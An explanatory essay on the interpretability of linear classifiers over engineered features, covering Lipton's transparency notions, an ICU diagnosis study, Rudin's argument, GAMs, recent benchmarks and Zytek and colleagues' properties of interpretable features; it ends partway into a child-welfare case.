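# When Linear Models over Engineered Features Can Be Understood by People

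## Linear classifiers and engineered features

A linear classifier sorts cases into classes by adding up weighted numbers and comparing the total with a threshold. Lenders use such models to estimate who will default, hospitals to estimate which patients are at risk, and mail programs to filter spam. At the beginning of the nineteenth century, Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet were already working with linear regression, the version that predicts a quantity instead of a class (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2020).

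Linear classifiers have a reputation for being interpretable, meaning that a person can see how they arrive at an output. This is partly justified, because anyone who can multiply and add can redo the calculation. The inputs may be ages and counts, but they may also be logarithms, statistical summaries of a year of measurements, or the outputs of a neural network. In those cases, a reader can check the arithmetic without any idea of what the inputs mean.

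### The score and the probability

Write x for the raw input, the data about one case as somebody recorded them: a payment history, a set of lab values, a text. The model does not work on x directly. A set of rules φ₁, …, φ_d (the Greek letter phi) each turn x into one number, and these numbers are the features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the intercept:

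score = b + w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

Cases that score above the threshold go into one class, and the rest go into the other. A training procedure uses past cases with known outcomes to choose b and the weights, which statisticians call coefficients.

Take a lender who wants to predict default. The following model has three features, and all its numbers are inventions for the sake of illustration:

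score = −3.0 + 0.8 × late payments in the past year + 2.0 × debt-to-income ratio − 0.5 × years in current job

An applicant with two late payments, debts worth half a year's income and two years in the current job gets a score of −3.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 − 1.0 = −1.4.

On its own, −1.4 means little. One tempting shortcut is to code the two classes as 0 and 1, fit an ordinary straight line and read the result as a probability. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* shows what goes wrong, using simulated data on tumour size: two extra data points tilt the line so far that a cut-off of 0.5 loses its meaning, and the line also runs past 1, where no probability can go. Logistic regression, the most familiar linear classifier, avoids this by passing the score through an S-shaped function that always lands between 0 and 1:

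p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

For the applicant, p is about 0.20, a one-in-five chance of default. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

Inverting the same relation shows what scale the score is on. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. UCLA's *FAQ How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* gives the example of an event with probability 0.8, which has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), is called the log-odds, and in logistic regression it equals the score. The model is therefore linear in the log-odds, not in the probability or the odds. A third late payment adds 0.8 to the applicant's score and raises the probability of default from 0.20 to 0.35. A fourth adds another 0.8 and raises the probability to 0.55. If the same applicant had eight late payments, the probability would already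 be near 0.97, and a ninth would add less than two percentage points. Each late payment multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^0.8, or about 2.2.

The lender still has to choose a probability threshold. The applicant gets the loan if the threshold is 0.5, but a cautious lender who uses the same weights and refuses everyone above 0.15 (a score of about −1.73) rejects the same applicant.

### Contributions

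The contribution of feature j for that case is its weight times its value, wⱼφⱼ(x). For the applicant, the contributions are +1.6 from late payments, +1.0 from debt and −1.0 from time in the job. The weights are the same for everybody, so contributions differ between cases only because the feature values do. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the list of weights as the global interpretation of a linear model and the weights combined with one case's values as the local one.

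A contribution is always relative to a baseline, which in the plain formula is a feature value of zero. The intercept is the score of a case whose features are all zero. For the lender, this is an applicant with no debt and no late payments on the first day of a new job, who has a default probability of about 5 per cent. Such an applicant could exist, but *Logistic Regression* uses a penguin model as its example, and there the intercept describes an impossible bird whose bill and flippers have zero length.

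So Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, measures each contribution from the average case instead, multiplying the weight by the difference between the feature value and its mean. This can change the explanation considerably. Suppose the lender's average applicant has one late payment, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.3 and four years in the job. Measured from that average, our applicant's contributions become +0.8, +0.4 and +1.0. Time in the job, which seemed to count in the applicant's favour when measured from zero, is now the largest reason for an above-average risk. Both accounts are correct, and both give a score of −1.4 when the contributions are added to the starting value, which is −3.0 when measuring from zero and the average score of −3.6 when measuring from the average. They answer different questions, and someone who asks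 why the score is so high usually wants a comparison with the average.

Rousseeuw applied this to a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applications, using a logistic regression that predicts success, unlike the invented example, which predicts default. The first applicant is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short loan to buy a television. Her predicted chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. All her contributions are above average except the one from a high interest rate, so a loan officer could explain the prediction to her in two sentences.

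### From raw records to features

Lenders hold records of instalments with due dates and payment dates. For a model to use the number of late payments in the past year, somebody has to decide to count them. This work is called feature engineering. The textbook *Feature Engineering and Selection* (2019) defines it as reworking the inputs so that a model can better capture their relationship with the outcome, and describes it as more of an art than the word "engineering" implies, since the best representation is rarely known in advance.

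The table applies eight common transformations to the raw records of the loan applicant, again with invented numbers.

| Transformation | Raw record | Rule | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | A year of instalments with due dates and payment dates | Number of instalments that arrived after the due date | 2 |
| Ratio | Debts of €20,000, yearly income of €40,000 | Debts divided by income | 0.5 |
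| Logarithm | Yearly income of €40,000 | Natural logarithm of income | 10.6 |
| Standardised value | Yearly income of €40,000 | Income minus the average (€36,000), divided by the standard deviation (€20,000) | 0.2 |
| One-hot code | "Self-employed", from the options employed, self-employed and retired | One yes/no feature per option | 0, 1, 0 |
| Bin | Age 34 | One yes/no feature per age band | 1 for "30 to 39", 0 for the rest |
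| Time-series summary | Twelve month-end account balances | Their average | 1,150 |
| Principal component | Standardised income (0.2), savings (−0.5) and credit limit (−1.0) | 0.60 × income + 0.60 × savings + 0.53 × credit limit | −0.71 |

A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal steps, so doubling an income adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm whether the income was €20,000 or €200,000. A standardised value is the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. With one-hot codes, modellers commonly leave out one category and read the weights of the others relative to it. A principal component is a mixture of several features. A statistical procedure sets the proportions, such as 0.60 and 0.53, to preserve as much of the variation among cases as possible, without regard to what they mean about borrowers.

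People engineer features partly because many models cannot take categories or missing values as input, as Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) note in *The Need for Interpretable Features*. Someone must convert the categories into numbers and replace the missing values with estimates.

The deeper reason for engineering features is that a linear model gives each feature a single weight, so every one-unit increase changes the score by the same amount. The tenth late payment adds 0.8, just as the first does. If the first late payment is a serious warning and the tenth adds hardly anything, no single weight will fit. Modellers can address this by replacing the count with its logarithm or dividing it into bins. Google's *Numerical data*, a page of its machine-learning course, explains that binning lets the model have a separate weight for each bin. *Polynomial transforms*, from the same course,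 shows a scatter plot of two tree species that no straight line can separate. The curve y = x² separates them cleanly, and adding x² as a feature lets a linear model represent that curve.

A weighted sum also cannot make the effect of one input depend on another. Suppose that heavy debt is harmless for people in secure jobs and dangerous for everyone else. In the lender's model, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5 adds 1.0 to the score whatever the other features are. Training does not create a feature that combines debt and job security, so somebody must add one, such as the product of the debt ratio and a yes/no feature for insecure work. Google calls such a product a feature cross and notes that the model is trained in the same way as before, with the product given its own weight like any other feature.

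Such choices can make a large difference to a linear model's performance, as *A Simple Example*, the opening of *Feature Engineering and Selection*, shows. It takes two skewed, correlated measurements, A and B, from a laboratory data set with two classes, and fits a logistic regression on 1,009 cases. On 1,010 further cases, the area under the ROC curve was 0.794. (This measures how well a model ranks cases of one class above cases of the other; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) Replacing A and B with 1/A and 1/B, with no other change, raised it to 0.848. A neural network on measurements without the inverse transformation also reached 0.848. So on this small data set with only two inputs, the linear model matched the more flexible one once a person had chosen a suitable transformation. The model was still linear, but the book adds that using inverses may make it harder to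 draw conclusions from it.

Features that let a linear model capture nonlinear patterns can be created automatically. *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (2020) describes a method, SAFE, that trains a complex model and examines how its output changes with each variable. SAFE then uses these patterns to create yes/no features and trains a simple model, such as a linear one, on them.

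### Where understanding can fail

A linear classifier's score must be linear in the features, but the features can depend on the raw input in any way. For example, a classifier could use the output of any opaque model as its only feature, φ₁(x), give it a weight of 1 and apply a threshold. This classifier meets the definition of linear and has only one weight, but it is exactly as hard to understand as the model inside it.

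A linear model is not interpretable if people can't understand its features, so the natural fix is to require features that they can understand. Guidotti and colleagues make an interpretable feature space a main requirement. The broader requirement that every part of a model make sense by itself is called decomposability. The remaining question is whether understanding every feature is enough to understand the model.

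Understanding can fail in three places, most obviously in the features. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who used a linear model to help screen reports of possible child abuse. They found that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, and little from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had chosen the features by hand and put them in ordinary English. Researchers disagree about how much transforming a feature harms a reader's understanding. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a case study on poverty estimation, counts logarithms and one-hot codes as non-interpretable outright, while Zytek and colleagues hold that it depends on who is reading.

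A weight can mislead even when its feature is easy to understand. If the lender writes the debt-to-income ratio as a percentage, 50 instead of 0.5, the weight falls from 2.0 to 0.02. The contribution is still 1.0 and every prediction stays the same, but a reader who ranks features by their weights would now put debt last instead of first. Molnar gives a similar example in *Visual Interpretation*, using a person's height in metres and in centimetres. Features that carry overlapping information are a worse problem, because a weight may have the opposite sign from the one it would have if its feature were used alone.

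The sum of the features' contributions can also be hard to understand. A reader can easily keep three contributions in mind, but the child-welfare model had more than 400 features, and understanding each one is not enough to understand what they do together. Molnar and colleagues say that linear models with hundreds of features and complex interaction terms are "not that interpretable anymore". The contributions also add up in log-odds, and hardly anyone thinks in log-odds.

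Whether any of these failures matters depends on what the reader wants to do. A developer looking for a fault in the lender's model needs to know how the program computed each feature. A loan officer needs reasons that apply to the particular applicant, and the applicant mostly wants to know what would change the answer. Rousseeuw's second German case is a young man who asks for a larger and longer loan and gets a predicted chance of success of 48 per cent. If he saw each feature's contribution, he could name a used car as the purpose, shorten the term and have his mother fill in the form, which gives more favourable values for age and sex. These changes raise the prediction to 89 per cent. He would understand the model well enough to raise his score, but he would not know whether its weight on sex reflects anything real about repayment, which an auditor would want to know.

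## The requirement that every part of a model be understandable

Researchers often recommend linear models over deep neural networks on the grounds that people can interpret them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word "interpretable" for several properties, mostly without defining it. Some of these properties concern explanations produced after a model is trained, such as a picture of the pixels that influenced an image classifier's output. Others concern transparency, or understanding how the model itself works. Lipton gave separate names to understanding a whole model, understanding its parts, and understanding the procedure that trained it.

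### Three kinds of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and do every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. The lender's three-feature model qualifies, since anyone with a pocket calculator can score an applicant in a minute. Size matters more than the type of model, so a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work that one case requires. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions, may contain thousands of questions even though each case meets only a dozen, so a person could check one decision without reading the whole tree. With a linear model, a person has to account for every feature with a nonzero weight in every case.

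Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter (in a linear model, the weights and the intercept) and calculation.

Algorithmic transparency is about training. Training a linear model provably reaches a single best set of weights, even on new data, provided that no feature exactly duplicates a combination of the others. Deep networks have no such guarantee. The guarantee is useful to a lender who retrains the model every month and wants the procedure to be predictable, but it doesn't help anyone understand the resulting weights.

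A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with a thousand features in plain English may be decomposable, but no one could simulate it in a reasonable time. A linear model with two principal components as its features is easy to simulate because it takes only two multiplications, but a reader who doesn't know what the components stand for can't explain its inputs. Both models are algorithmically transparent. Lipton adds that human decision-makers have none of the three properties.

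### What decomposability demands

Lipton equates decomposability with what Lou and colleagues called intelligibility in 2012. His examples are a decision tree whose questions correspond to plain descriptions, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a linear model whose weights represent how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome.

The strictest part of the requirement is that each input must be understandable individually. Some linear models fail this however simple their arithmetic, and Lipton names those with "highly engineered or anonymous features". An anonymous feature is one whose meaning the reader never learns, such as a column that a data provider has renamed V7 to protect customers' privacy. Of the lender's transformed records, the count of late payments would pass, the principal component would probably fail, and the logarithm would fall somewhere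 in between.

Lipton warns against accepting decomposability blindly, because weights that look intuitive can depend heavily on which other features the modeller included and how they were prepared. For example, the weight on flu vaccination can change sign when the modeller adds age to the model.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use Lipton's three categories to classify the models in a large benchmark, but they relax the requirement for decomposability. They count a model as decomposable if people can analyse its components independently of one another. Linear models qualify because each feature has one weight, whose sign and size directly indicate the feature's contribution. This definition does not consider what the features mean. Billa and colleagues even classify polynomial regression, a linear model whose features include squares, cubes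 and products of the original inputs, as decomposable, although they say elsewhere that its formulas take significantly more effort to interpret.

They needed criteria that a researcher can apply from the formula alone, because nobody can ask human readers about models fitted to 216 data sets. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) similarly rate models with stars on criteria such as additivity, sparsity and smoothness, and they give the family that includes logistic regression four out of four. None of the named criteria concerns what the features mean. Sudjianto and Zhang say separately that the features need to be interpretable too, and they advise choosing ones with a real meaning in practice. The four-star rating therefore assumes that the model's features are already interpretable.

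Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* that it is "inaccurate and often misleading" to describe linear models as intrinsically interpretable, because a model that a practitioner reads easily may be almost a black box to everyone else. In their framework, an explanation consists of evidence taken from the model and an interpretation that gives this evidence a meaning. The weights of a linear model are the best possible evidence, since they describe the model completely. The usual interpretation, that a larger weight means a larger contribution, is also faithful to the calculation once the features are on a common scale. But nobody can guarantee that the explanation will make sense to a person without training.

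The two camps disagree less than it seems. Rizzo and colleagues accept that the weights describe the calculation accurately, and Billa and colleagues say that many aspects of interpretability depend on subjective human judgement. They disagree about whether "interpretability" should apply to a formula by itself or to a formula together with its reader. The first usage is convenient for ranking algorithms on hundreds of data sets, but only the second helps in deciding whether a loan officer can check a model, because a formula that breaks down into V7, V12 and V31 gives the officer nothing to check.

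### From understood features to an understood model

People who call a linear model interpretable because its features are interpretable rely on an argument that they rarely spell out. It needs three premises:

1. The reader understands each feature.
2. The reader can tell from each weight what its feature does.
3. Someone who understands the parts of a sum understands the sum.

If all three hold, the reader understands the model.

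Rizzo and colleagues' objection applies to the first premise, which may hold for one reader and fail for another. The premise also becomes less likely to hold as modellers transform features to improve accuracy. Rizzo and colleagues mention that taking logarithms can improve a model's fit but make it less interpretable. Their remark is about fuzzy models, which are sets of verbal rules that can have linear formulas as outputs, but it matters for medicine generally because many clinical measurements have skewed distributions that give modellers a reason to use a logarithm.

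The second premise is ambiguous. As a claim about the formula, it is true by definition, since the weight on late payments is what one more late payment adds to the score. Readers usually want a stronger claim, about whether late payments go with default among real borrowers and perhaps whether they are a sign of something that causes it. A reader who confuses the two claims mistakes a fact about the formula for a fact about borrowers. Lipton's warning about fragile weights applies to the stronger claim.

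The definition of decomposability does not support the third premise, which is why Lipton needs simulatability as a separate notion. A large number of features can make a model hard to understand, but so can just two engineered features that draw on the same raw input. Suppose the lender adds yearly income to the model, with a weight of +0.01 per thousand euros, next to the debt-to-income ratio with its weight of 2.0. The positive weight suggests that higher earners are riskier. Now the applicant with debts of €20,000 gets a raise from €40,000 to €50,000. The income feature adds 0.1 to the score, but the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and subtracts 0.2, so the raise lowers the predicted risk. A reader who understood both features and both weights could still get the effect of a raise wrong if they didn't notice that income appears in both features.

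### Why linearity alone guarantees nothing

Using an opaque model's output f(x) as the only feature φ(x), with a weight of 1, also works for models that produce probabilities. If f produces a probability p, let the feature be log(p/(1−p)), and logistic regression with an intercept of 0 will return p. Every classifier is therefore linear over some feature, so calling a model linear rules nothing out unless the features are restricted. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines linearity relative to a fixed set of features, so changing the set changes what counts as linear.

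This construction is a useful test for definitions of interpretability. It is decomposable in the sense of Billa and colleagues because it has one component with one weight, and the weight's sign and size show the contribution. It is algorithmically transparent because, once f exists, training it means finding two numbers. It is also simulatable if the reader is given the value of φ(x) in advance. Lipton's requirement that the input itself have an intuitive explanation rules it out as interpretable.

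A neural network classifier comes close to this construction, which nobody would present as an interpretable model. Its last layer is usually a logistic regression over features computed by the earlier layers. If an engineer freezes those earlier layers and retrains only the last one, the training is as well understood as that of any logistic regression. The network is still as opaque as before, because all of its opacity is in the features.

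A milder case is common in banking. Sudjianto and Zhang, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, give the FICO score, an American credit rating, as an example of an input whose effect should agree with business knowledge: people with low scores should get higher predicted default rates. The score is itself the output of another company's model. According to Lipton, that company trains its credit models by logistic regression on binned features such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Loan officers still understand the score well enough to explain a decision, because they know what it is meant to measure and which direction is bad, but they could not recompute it or find an error in it.

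### A test in intensive care

A linear model isn't guaranteed to be understandable if its features aren't, so it matters whether linear models can predict well with understandable features. Lipton doubts that they can because, in his view, they often need heavy feature engineering to match deep networks, which can work on raw or lightly processed inputs. People choosing between the two must then often trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability.

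His evidence is a study of diagnosis in a children's intensive care unit. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) used records of 10,401 stays at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, each at least 12 hours long. The records held 13 variables, including heart rate, blood glucose and urine output. The task was to predict which of 128 diagnoses each patient had. Patients averaged slightly more than two diagnoses each.

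Staff took vital signs about once an hour but blood tests only about once a day, so a table with one row per hour has many gaps. The gaps are informative because staff measure more often when they are worried, but a linear model can make little use of this. The researchers could fill each gap with a zero and add a yes/no feature that marks the value as missing, but that feature would have a single weight θ. If the measurement has weight w, adding θ has the same effect as filling in the value θ/w. For example, if w were 0.02 per beat per minute and θ were 1.8, the model would treat every missing heart rate as 90. A recurrent neural network, which processes the data hour by hour and retains information from earlier hours, might use the other data to infer that one child's heart rate is missing because of a walk and another's because of an emergency.

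To help the linear model, Lipton and colleagues engineered 624 features by computing 12 summaries of each variable over the whole stay and over three parts of it. The summaries included the first and last values, the maximum, the median and the slope of a fitted line. Another 416 features described gaps in the measurements, such as how often staff measured the variable and how soon they first did so. The best scores for each kind of model on patients held back from training were as follows.

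| Model | Features | AUC, all predictions pooled | AUC, average over diagnoses | Correct diagnoses among ten suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Hourly values and markers for gaps | 0.824 | 0.744 | 1.05 |
| Logistic regression | Engineered | 0.847 | 0.775 | 1.17 |
| Feedforward neural network | Engineered | 0.867 | 0.816 | 1.20 |
| Recurrent neural network | Hourly values and markers for gaps | 0.873 | 0.825 | 1.22 |

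AUC is the area under the ROC curve. In the pooled version, a method that uses only the frequency of each diagnosis already gets 0.71, because it ranks common diagnoses above rare ones. The differences between the models are therefore larger than they look.

Feature engineering closed about half the gap between the linear model and the recurrent network on the pooled measure, and less than 40 per cent of it on the average over diagnoses. Lipton later cited the study as a case where linear models can only approach recurrent networks by giving up decomposability. The study itself reported that the feedforward network with engineered features approached the recurrent one, but said only that the linear model improved significantly. The engineered features made the linear model less decomposable, and it still performed worse than the recurrent network.

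It is less clear how much harder the engineered features made the model to understand. Many of them are ordinary. A nurse knows what the highest heart rate of the last 12 hours is, and would probably rather hear about that than about the heart rate in the seventh hour of the middle stretch, which is the kind of feature the "raw" linear model used. Others are obscure, such as the standard deviation of the missing-value indicator, which is largest when a variable is missing exactly half the time. The researchers tried to keep the features about missing values simple and intuitive, but they did not test whether clinicians understood them. The number of features is at least as big a problem as their meaning. With 1,040 features and 128 diagnoses, the engineered model has about 133,000 weights, and the weight on a median heart rate means little by itself when the model also includes the mean,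 quartiles and maximum of the same heart rate. But the raw model already had 936 features, so it was not simulatable either.

Lipton is also generous to the recurrent network when he says that it keeps decomposability. His definition requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. The network's inputs are hourly heart rates and blood pressures that any doctor can read, but its parameters have no such explanation. Its last layer is a logistic regression over 128 learned features, none of which has a name. The understandable inputs still help someone study the network's behaviour from outside, for instance by seeing which measurements change a prediction.

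### Rudin's reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability. She writes that when tabular data have naturally meaningful features and are properly preprocessed, complex classifiers such as deep networks and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules.

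Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, new manhole inspection records and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The large gains came when the team read the results, noticed errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessed it. The most accurate final models were sparse and used meaningful features that the team had developed over these rounds. If that is typical, making a model readable raises accuracy rather than lowers it, because it helps people make better features. Comparisons on a fixed data set, such as the one from Los Angeles, don't measure this benefit.

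She also cites COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and previous offences predict equally well. This is strong evidence that COMPAS's complexity doesn't improve its predictions, though it concerns a problem where a few facts about a person seem to account for most of what anyone can predict.

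Rudin and Lipton contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Rudin's argument depends on having a table of meaningful features, which the intensive care unit did not supply. The researchers had to build one by summarizing streams of irregular measurements, and their summaries lost information that the recurrent network could use. A team that worked with the hospital's doctors over several rounds, as Rudin's did with the grid, might have found 30 features that did better than these 1,040. Neither the study nor Rudin's examples show whether that would have worked. Her argument is strongest where meaningful features already exist or where people have time to look for them.

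### Generalized additive models

Some feature engineering, such as taking logarithms or binning, serves only to bend a straight line. A generalized additive model, or GAM, makes this unnecessary. It keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve that training fits to the data:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

In the lender's case, the curve for late payments might start at 0, rise to 0.9 for one late payment and 1.3 for two, and level off at 1.6 for five or more. The feature is still the number of late payments, and a loan officer can read its contribution off a graph.

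Formally, a GAM is a linear model over learned features f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂) and so on, each with a weight of 1. The same construction can turn any classifier into a linear one. But each learned feature in a GAM depends on a single input, so a person can plot it and see all of it at once, which isn't possible for an arbitrary function of all the inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang give GAMs three and a half stars, half a star less than linear models.

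There are several ways to learn each feature's curve. Explainable boosting machines use gradient boosting, which adds up many small corrections. They can also include joint effects of two features, which a reader can view as a coloured map. Interpretable generalized additive neural networks start with a straight line for every feature and depart from it only where needed to fit the data.

GAMs do not affect the first premise of the argument, since a curve over an incomprehensible feature is incomprehensible. They also need each input to be meaningful on its own. In intensive care, a modeller would still have to summarise the hourly measurements before fitting a GAM, and would then have to interpret 1,040 curves per diagnosis instead of 1,040 weights. Concept bottlenecks are one attempt to address this problem, by first using a neural network to turn such raw inputs into named concepts.

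### What recent comparisons show

Billa and colleagues benchmarked 16 interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 binary classification data sets. The data were tabular, and the researchers did little feature engineering beyond one-hot encoding and rescaling.

When the task was to predict a quantity, linear models ranked near the bottom. Explainable boosting machines did best, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Polynomial regression improved on plain linear regression as Lipton describes, by adding engineered features until the formula became hard to read. But explainable boosting machines outperformed it using curves over the original features. On tables like these, then, a modeller can get more accuracy than plain linear regression offers without using obscure features.

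For classification, by contrast, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic method) did badly, and the other methods, including logistic regression, overlapped too much to rank. Logistic regression did better relative to the other methods on data sets where a single feature separated the classes well. This fits Rudin's claim that good features make the choice of algorithm unimportant, but does not confirm it. The benchmark contained no black-box models, and a deep network or a random forest might have beaten every method tested. Billa and colleagues report that Kruschel and colleagues (2025), who concentrated on GAMs, found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That finding depends on how interpretability was measured, and Billa and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that the comparison's criteria ranked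 decision trees low on interpretability.

All of this assumes that the model will be used on data like the data it was trained on. Lin and colleagues show that a flexible model's advantage can become a disadvantage when the model is used elsewhere, such as in another hospital. Suppose that the true relationship consists of a linear part, which is the same everywhere, and a nonlinear part g, which the flexible model has learned perfectly in the first hospital. In the second hospital, the nonlinear part has the same shape but a different strength, c × g. The linear model ignores it, so its average squared error is proportional to c². The flexible model applies g at full strength, so its error is proportional to (1 − c)². The linear model is therefore more accurate whenever c is less than one half. This is a special case of a more general result, which assumes that the inputs have the same distribution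 in both places and that the linear part is stable. Lin and colleagues stress that linear relationships can also fail to transfer.

The intensive care study tested its models on patients from the same hospital, and part of the recurrent network's lead came from patterns in when staff took measurements. That lead might shrink at a hospital with different routines, but the linear model would also do worse there because 416 of its features describe measurement gaps. Billa and colleagues simulated a shift by testing models on a range of outcomes left out of training. Polynomial regression dropped in the ranking, plain linear models with few nonzero weights held up relatively well, and explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression stayed at the top.

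## What makes a single feature understandable

The case for linear models depends on the reader understanding every feature, but researchers seldom say what that understanding involves. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mention machine learning along with "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase, and found 106. Of these, 49 claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of the 49 gave a concrete definition. Counting brief and context-specific attempts, 30 of the 106 papers defined the term or offered a way to quantify it. Only one measured feature interpretability directly, with a user study.

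A search for one phrase will miss studies that tested the same thing under another name, so the count of one is probably too low. The definitions are a bigger problem. Seven papers called a feature interpretable if people had selected or engineered it, or if it resembled features that people select. Every feature in the child-welfare model would meet that definition, yet the model's readers found some of them baffling.

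### Ten properties

Zytek and colleagues replace the word "interpretable" with a list of properties that a feature can have. Their example is a model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | Meaning | A feature that has it | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Its name uses words or codes that the reader knows | "Colour is blue" | "x12" |
| Human-worded | Its description is the one most natural to the reader | Colour: blue | "Colour is blue": true |
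| Understandable | It refers to something in the world that the reader can reason about | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to believe that it is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Colour |
| Abstract concept | It combines several raw inputs into an idea that the reader uses | Quality | Horsepower |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data behind it | Yearly miles travelled | Quality |
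| Simulatable | The reader knows enough to recompute it from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled |
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower | Colour |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts its format | Horsepower | Colour, as a category |
| Model-ready | It has exactly the form that the model used in training | Normalised horsepower | Horsepower |

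"Yearly miles travelled" is not simulatable because it could be a total, an average or a trend. Lipton applies "simulatable" to a whole model, but here it describes whether a person can compute a single feature. Every simulatable feature is trackable, every human-worded feature is readable, and every model-ready feature is model-compatible.

A feature is meaningful if the reader expects it to affect the outcome, so a feature can be understandable without being meaningful. Everyone understands what a car's colour is, but few people would expect it to affect top speed. Colour might still be meaningful in a model of resale prices. Whether a feature is predictive depends on the data rather than on what the reader believes. If the fast cars in a data set happened to be mostly red, colour would predict speed there, even though few readers would find it meaningful.

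A person can recompute a feature without understanding it. A loan officer with a calculator can turn an income of €40,000 into its natural logarithm, 10.6, and still have no idea what to conclude about a borrower from 10.6. But officers can reason about a FICO score even though they can't recompute it.

### Which readers need which properties

Developers build and test models, so they care most about features that are predictive and model-ready. Decision makers such as loan officers usually know their field but not machine learning, and are more interested in the case they are deciding than in the model. They tend to need features that are understandable, human-worded and meaningful. People affected by a decision often know neither machine learning nor the field, so wording that suits a loan officer may still be unclear to an applicant. Zytek and colleagues worked mostly with decision makers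 and report little about applicants. Their list also omits whether a person can act on a feature, which is what a rejected applicant is most likely to ask.

Decision makers differ among themselves too. The list comes from five projects, and each group of experts wanted something else:

- Clinicians who were predicting complications after heart surgery found an average heart rate more useful when they could see the original heart-rate signal next to it.
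- Security analysts preferred the raw network logs to any feature computed from them, because their next step was to look up the particular internet domains that a suspect machine had contacted.
- Satellite operators asked to know which values were real measurements and which ones the software had filled in.
- For people who run online courses, the most useful features were abstract concepts such as "participation", which combines hours of video watched with attempts at homework.

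A developer therefore can't make a feature interpretable to every user. An average heart rate, for example, might suit an administrator but not a surgeon.

### Recomputing features by hand

Yadav, Rahmattalabi and colleagues (2017) made the only direct measurement the review found, in *Explanations Systems for Influential Maximizations Algorithms*. They studied an algorithm that chooses which homeless young people to recruit so that information about HIV spreads through their friendships. They wanted to explain its choices with decision trees, favoring trees whose features people could understand. Their 20 candidate features all described the chosen people's position in the network.

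They recruited 35 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker read a definition of every feature and saw a worked example, and then had to calculate the feature for a new choice of people in a network they had not seen before. The analysis used only the 21 workers who passed a validation game. For each feature t, it compared the distribution of their answers, Mₜ, with the distribution of the correct values, Pₜ:

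interpretability of t = 1 − EarthMover(Mₜ, Pₜ)

The earth mover's distance measures how much of one distribution must be moved, and how far, to match another. After rescaling, degree (the number of direct friends) scored 1.0, closeness (how few steps away everyone else is) scored 0.71, PageRank scored 0.28, and the clustering coefficient scored 0.25. Betweenness (how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others) scored 0. Rescaling gives the worst feature in the set a 0 even if some answers about it were right.

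As Zytek and colleagues point out, this test measures whether a feature is simulatable. The workers were given the definition and had to apply it correctly, but they weren't asked what the result meant. Betweenness is laborious to calculate by hand even in a small network, but a social worker can immediately grasp the idea behind it, that of a go-between. Among the lender's features, the test would probably rank the logarithm of income above a FICO score, although loan officers understand the FICO score better.

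It is also unclear whether people make better use of high-scoring features. Yadav and colleagues used the scores to choose explanations, then tested them on other workers. With an explanation based on a single feature, 36 per cent of workers correctly changed their answer as it advised, compared with 24 per cent who made such a change without any explanation. But every version of the system used the scores in some way, so the study had no version without them for comparison.

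### The child-welfare model

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a first-hand account of the child-welfare project. A county in Colorado was introducing a lasso regression (a linear model whose training pushes many weights to zero) with 461 features covering matters such as the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and court involvement. The model predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years, and converted this into a score from 1 to 20. A team of screeners discusses each case for five to ten minutes before deciding whether to investigate it.

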